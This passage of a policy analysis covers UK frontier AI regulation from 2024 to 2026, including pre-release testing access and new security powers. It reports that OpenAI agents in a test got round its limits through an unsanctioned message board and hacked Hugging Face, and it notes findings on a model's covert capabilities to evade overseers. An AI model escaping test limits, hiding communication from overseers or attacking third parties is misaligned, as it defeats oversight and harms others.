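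Kyle opened that debate by expressing regret that the consultation had coincided with the bill and that the government, by stating a preference, had seemed to take sides. He had thought an opt-out could bring the two industries together but now accepted that it could not. He still opposed the amendment, arguing that it would give him powers without enforcement or any indication of how to use them, and that his successors might use them in "vastly different ways". He also argued that developers had copied much of the material abroad, beyond the reach of British law. He promised to set up expert working groups and later to propose a "comprehensive" law covering transparency, licensing and payment.

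Kyle's critics did not want to wait for a new law. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, said training commercial AI on British copyrighted work without permission was already illegal, and that a new law would come too late for many creative workers. Kyle replied that existing law was certain but "not fit for purpose". John Whittingdale, a former Conservative culture secretary, expected working groups and more consultation to take another few years. Polly Billington, a Labour MP, asked Kyle to take reserve powers now in case voluntary transparency failed, and he refused. Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party called the government's position a "Just trust me" homily and said nobody agreed with it except the AI companies.

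Ministers eventually kept copyright obligations on developers out of the data bill. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* reports that on 6 June Kyle also announced a cross-party group of parliamentarians to help develop the policy. The promised copyright law and the overdue safety bill were now part of the same plan. Bryant defended this approach in the Commons on 10 June, saying that a compromise needed "all the bits of the jigsaw". He cited as a precedent the Digital Economy Act 2010, which had gone through a white paper and both Houses. Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* records him then admitting that most of that Act was so controversial that it never took effect.

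A wide bill takes longer because ministers must settle more arguments before publishing it. A frontier safety bill would have directly affected a handful of companies, most of which had accepted its principles at Bletchley, and one department could have written it. Copyright brings in musicians, publishers, broadcasters, AI firms of every size and the culture department, and these groups disagree about who should be paid and for what. In a combined bill, the safety clauses have to wait for a settlement on copyright, even if nobody objects to them. Kyle had described a similar danger in December, telling the science committee he did not want to "tumble into" a law that tried to name every use of AI and got bogged down.

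A practical argument for covering safety and copyright in one bill was that peers would surely have tried to add copyright amendments to any AI bill. They had already attached them to a data bill that, as Kyle pointed out, did not mention AI. By mid-2025, a bill limited to safety might not have stayed that way for long. But the government could have introduced one in the autumn of 2024, before the copyright dispute took over its timetable.

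### Arguments over whether to wait

Some outside researchers gave ministers reasons to be careful. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* supported an effective bill but called it a complex task, because experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing, what future systems would be able to do and how to evaluate them. This is a strong argument against writing detailed safety standards into an Act, but a weaker one against making companies disclose their test results, since a government that is unsure about the risks needs the data more.

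Ritchie and colleagues thought frontier models were already powerful enough to justify a law, and wanted a stronger one than Kyle had proposed. They suggested that it might cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, or those close to the largest model at any given time. Developers would have to keep risks to society tolerable, protect their models from theft and give regulators relevant information. A regulator with enforcement powers would supervise them, but companies would have some freedom in how they complied. They answered the economic objection by arguing that most of the gains from AI would come from people using it, which such a law would barely affect. They added that a serious accident might do more harm to the industry than regulation, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island had done to nuclear power.

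There were business arguments both for and against a bill. Jackson cited a Microsoft estimate that taking five years longer to roll out AI could cost more than £150 billion, and warned that strict rules might deter large technology firms from expanding in Britain. But the estimate concerns slow adoption, and Kyle had promised not to impose new rules on companies that only used AI. Giving businesses certainty was a reason to legislate sooner. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had warned the Conservative government in 2024 that innovation might suffer if businesses did not know what rules to expect. Kyle made the same argument for his own bill that July, but he prolonged the uncertainty by promising legislation for a year without publishing any.

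### Kyle's meetings with technology companies

In May 2025 Kyle also faced public criticism for being too close to large technology companies. Stacey and Milmo (2025), in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms*, reported that he had met people from or close to the technology sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his predecessor, Michelle Donelan. In July Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) reported 15 meetings with seven American companies or their representatives in the first quarter of 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. According to Briefly's *Minister accused of being too close to big tech*, a summary of The Guardian's report, Tim Flagg of UKAI, who had welcomed the decision not to sign the Paris declaration, worried that this focus on the largest firms would sideline thousands of smaller ones.

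Kyle answered in July, in his speech at Google's London conference. "To this crime, I plead guilty", he said, adding that meeting technology companies "is the job", as was meeting bereaved families, regulators and people from the creative industries. He put the rate at about twice a week, though 28 meetings in six months is closer to one a week. His defence is reasonable as far as the number of meetings goes, because a minister who wants to regulate a handful of companies has to talk to them. The count also doesn't show what the companies asked for or whether he agreed.

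City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back* reported that Kyle had offered to "advocate" for Amazon with the competition regulator while the regulator was investigating the company, and that the investigation was later dropped. In response to a freedom of information request, DSIT (2025) partly released papers that list a meeting with Amazon on 9 July 2024, days after the election, and one with the regulator a week later. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* quoted Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a technology campaign and litigation group, as saying that Kyle was "acting as the honourable member for Silicon Valley". Kyle did not mention the Amazon offer in his Google speech.

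City AM also reported that Google's AI chief was invited to "sense check" Labour's AI framework within weeks of the election. This bears more directly on the frontier AI bill, because Google was one of the companies it would have bound. Ministers often show plans to the businesses they will affect, but a good public consultation lets everyone else respond too. Kyle had promised such a consultation that same month, but critics of the companies never got to take part in one while he was Science Secretary.

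## Where the two positions part: the evidence up to December 2026

When Liz Kendall took over DSIT in September 2025, the government had not published a bill. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* cited YouGov polling in which nearly four in five Britons supported an AI regulator and 90% wanted developers to get approval before training a frontier model. Kyle had proposed only that developers give notice. In December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

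Kyle stayed involved in AI policy from the business department. In January, Kendall and Kyle (2026) praised regulators in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* for their progress in putting growth "at the heart of operations" and asked them to keep making progress. Keir Starmer's government reportedly explored a law on pre-release testing, but no law had resulted by July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer, dismissed Kyle and abolished DSIT. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table.

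In July the institute ran 122 cyber tests on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions. It found no harm outside the tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that Narayan defended the voluntary system but would not rule out a testing law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that in September the government declined to back a Labour MP's bill to ban superintelligent AI, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government unable to agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

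### Does voluntary access hold?

Until the summer of 2026, ministers had a decent case that it did. They told the House of Lords in May that the institute had worked with all the frontier companies before they released models, and in June that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, as Westminster Brief records. The access had produced results by April, when the institute found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

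Outsiders could not check the general claim, however. In January a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, so if a company had withheld a model from the institute, the public would probably have learned of it from a journalist.

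On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of approved partners, alongside Fable 5.1, a version with safeguards for general use. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute. That claim is doubtful, because Politico reported in 2024 that three companies, including Anthropic, had failed to share models in the agreement's early months. Still, the Mythos 5.1 launch was a clear step back from the access ministers had described in June.

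Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time. British officials suspected that it was falling into line with the Trump administration. The Cabinet Office did not criticise the company, and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web suggested that Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if the institute received Anthropic's next model in time to test it before release.

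The next launch came three weeks later, on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both firms to keep these models from British testers until American officials had examined them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy may also explain what happened to Mythos 5.1, but that is an inference.

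The British government regained its access through diplomacy. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would continue testing models before release, after work with the companies and Washington. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" about the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). On 3 December Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, confirmed that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

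The voluntary system failed for about six weeks and then recovered. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected worse to come, and called any British strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testers as trying to govern American technology. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, instead argued that governments should make independent testing compulsory, because an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth".

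Newton-Rex is right about the lack of enforcement powers. But a British legal duty would have left Anthropic and OpenAI facing conflicting demands from the British and American governments. They might have cited that duty as a reason to refuse the White House, or kept the models out of Britain until the Americans had finished.

Kyle's own proposal would have done less than either man's argument implies. Taking his four duties from opposition in turn:

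- **Notice before training.** Mythos 5.1 would probably have been above any sensible threshold, though a law would have had to say whether an updated version counts as a new model. Ministers would have known it was coming. They would not have been able to examine it.
- **Safety tests under independent oversight.** Anthropic did run safety tests. In its system card, the safety document it publishes with each release, Anthropic states that it carried out most of the evaluations itself and also used outside evaluators, whose findings fed into the decision to launch. Had Parliament chosen the institute as the overseer, it would have had some part in the process, but perhaps only in reviewing Anthropic's work.
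- **Safety test data.** This duty would have applied most directly. Anthropic would have owed the government its full results, including any it did not publish. Kyle set no deadline, though, so the data could have arrived after the launch.
- **Information security.** The duty would have applied, but it has no bearing on who gets to test a model.

None of these would have given the institute access to the model itself, which matters because some findings are hard to check on paper. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 showed "somewhat stronger covert capabilities than we have seen in previous models", which bear on whether a model could act against its instructions and hide this from its overseers. The company concluded that the overall risk had not risen since its August assessment. The institute could have checked that reasoning with the test data, but it would have needed access to the model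 to look for behaviour that Anthropic had missed.

Full disclosure would still have been useful in September, when the institute had no model to examine. A legal duty to submit models for testing before release would have settled the matter, but Kyle did not promise one.

### Would a British law cost access or investment?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected that stronger law on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". According to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, he also thought a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive. He said no country could pass such a law alone, because much of the race was between the United States and China, and that having rules with nobody to regulate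 was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials worried more narrowly that a new regulator could cause the institute to lose its early access to American models.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This answers the claim that there would be nobody to regulate, since a company with British customers can be regulated. But Reynolds's fear remains, because a company that dislikes the terms can stop selling in Britain or delay its products there. Whether a company would do so depends on what the law requires.

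Companies already operate under frontier AI laws elsewhere. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models, and it supplies the European market through an Irish subsidiary. Sending test results to the UK government would be a small extra burden for a company that already documents its risk assessments for two other jurisdictions. OpenAI went further and called for UK legislation in September 2026. Its support doesn't prove that a law would be harmless, since an established company may gain from rules that bind newcomers, and there was no bill whose details it could endorse. But it is hard to believe that a UK law would have driven OpenAI away regardless of what it required.

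Reynolds argued against compulsory testing before release, which could delay a launch and would hand a valuable model to a foreign government. His argument is much weaker against the disclosure duty that Kyle promised but did not deliver.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. Yet Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as older laws or the companies' commercial choices. The EU has an AI Act and much other digital regulation, and its rate was four percentage points higher. That difference matters, particularly to people who defend computer networks and need the newest tools quickly, but it is far smaller than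 a loss of access.

The European case also gives reason to doubt that a law would secure access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and it still did not have Mythos 5.1. Britain's restraint on regulation did not protect its access either. On 12 June the US government barred everyone except American nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. Washington lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A supporter of Reynolds could fairly answer that a country this exposed should avoid provoking Washington further. That argument is better than the one about companies leaving, but it is more about the White House's mood than the contents of any bill.

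The results of Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan are weaker evidence on this question than either side might like. Westminster Brief reports that by June 2026 ministers were putting £1.6 billion into what they called sovereign AI, with £500 million for British AI firms through a dedicated fund and £1.1 billion through a plan for AI hardware. Clifford had asked for a body that would invest in British companies, so this part of the plan was under way.

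In February 2026 The Spectator Australia reported two problems that were unrelated to a frontier AI law. It quoted a frustrated official who said that Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, had few grid connections to give out and did not want to put data centres ahead of wind farms. The article also said that NHS England had told family doctors not to use AI transcription tools that the government had recommended.

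Investment totals cannot show what such a law would have cost, because Britain never passed one and there is no way to observe what would have happened if it had. Money may have arrived because ministers held back, or because companies everywhere were building data centres. Projects may have stalled for lack of electricity. The period is also a poor test of how investors behave without regulation, since ministers kept promising a bill throughout Kyle's time at DSIT and investors had to allow for the chance that they would introduce one. The £1.6 billion is public money, so it is not evidence of how a private company would respond to a duty to disclose. Better evidence would come from comparing what the same companies did in places with different rules, as the research on delayed releases does, or from records of what they told ministers they would do if the bill went ahead.

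### Will security powers do instead?

While ministers resisted a testing law, they began to seek other powers, partly under pressure from an accident in July 2026. Several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, still chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also challenged Matt Clifford's move to a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford, whose plan had set the direction of Kyle's policy, intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

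Narayan set out the government's approach on 12 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would:

- use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, after two pilots had helped identify and fix more than 1,000 potential ones;
- look at how companies and operators could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses;
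- plan the response to a major incident involving AI agents, which might unfold faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for;
- explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so that essential services such as hospitals and utilities had better protection from AI, including from systems that evade human oversight.

Incident reporting would fill a gap in Kyle's code, which included no duty to tell the government promptly when something went wrong. Ministers should hear about events like the Hugging Face attack within hours.

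In his speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. He compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws protecting children in mills had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is a good one, but it points the other way from what he intended, because the institute already has more than a hundred experts and lacks a law for them to enforce.

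Within two weeks of the speech, the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers had carried over from the previous session of Parliament. Smith, a critic of the clause, wrote that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that refused. She wrote that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer, which would count as a "critical supplier". This could include open models.

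The clause is in some respects much tougher than Kyle's statutory code, which had no penalties and no power of inspection. But his duties would have applied to every frontier developer all the time, whereas the clause would give ministers powers they might never use. Kyle also aimed at a handful of companies because of what their models could do. Regulating through critical suppliers depends instead on who uses a model, so it might cover a modest system that helps to run a power station and miss a far more capable one that no essential service has bought.

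The hardest case is a model still inside its developer's laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and they did damage without any hospital or utility using them. Ministers might be able to regulate OpenAI through its other products, but a law written for frontier developers would cover it directly. Kyle's duty to give notice before training would at least have applied at the right stage.

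Smith objected mainly to the lack of scrutiny. The government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Less than two weeks earlier, the Cabinet Office had promised to work through any measures in detail with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. A separate frontier AI bill, with the consultation Kyle had promised in 2024, would have given MPs and companies far more time to debate such powers.

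The clause is also hard to reconcile with what Reynolds said six weeks later. If Smith described it correctly, the government had asked Parliament for power to make developers test their models, and then the business secretary warned that Britain could lose access to those models if it made independent testing compulsory. A minister could argue that a reserve power is less provocative than a duty that applies to every release. But American officials may not see much difference, and a company asked to open its systems to British inspectors might rather have a predictable duty to hand over data.

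Constantin notes that in the week before Reynolds's interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm. She may have meant a norm without a law behind it, which is roughly what Burnham is pursuing abroad. He has called for international agreement on four "guardrails" for AI and promised to put safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. If he succeeds, that would answer Reynolds's objection to acting alone and return Britain to the voluntary method of Bletchley Park.
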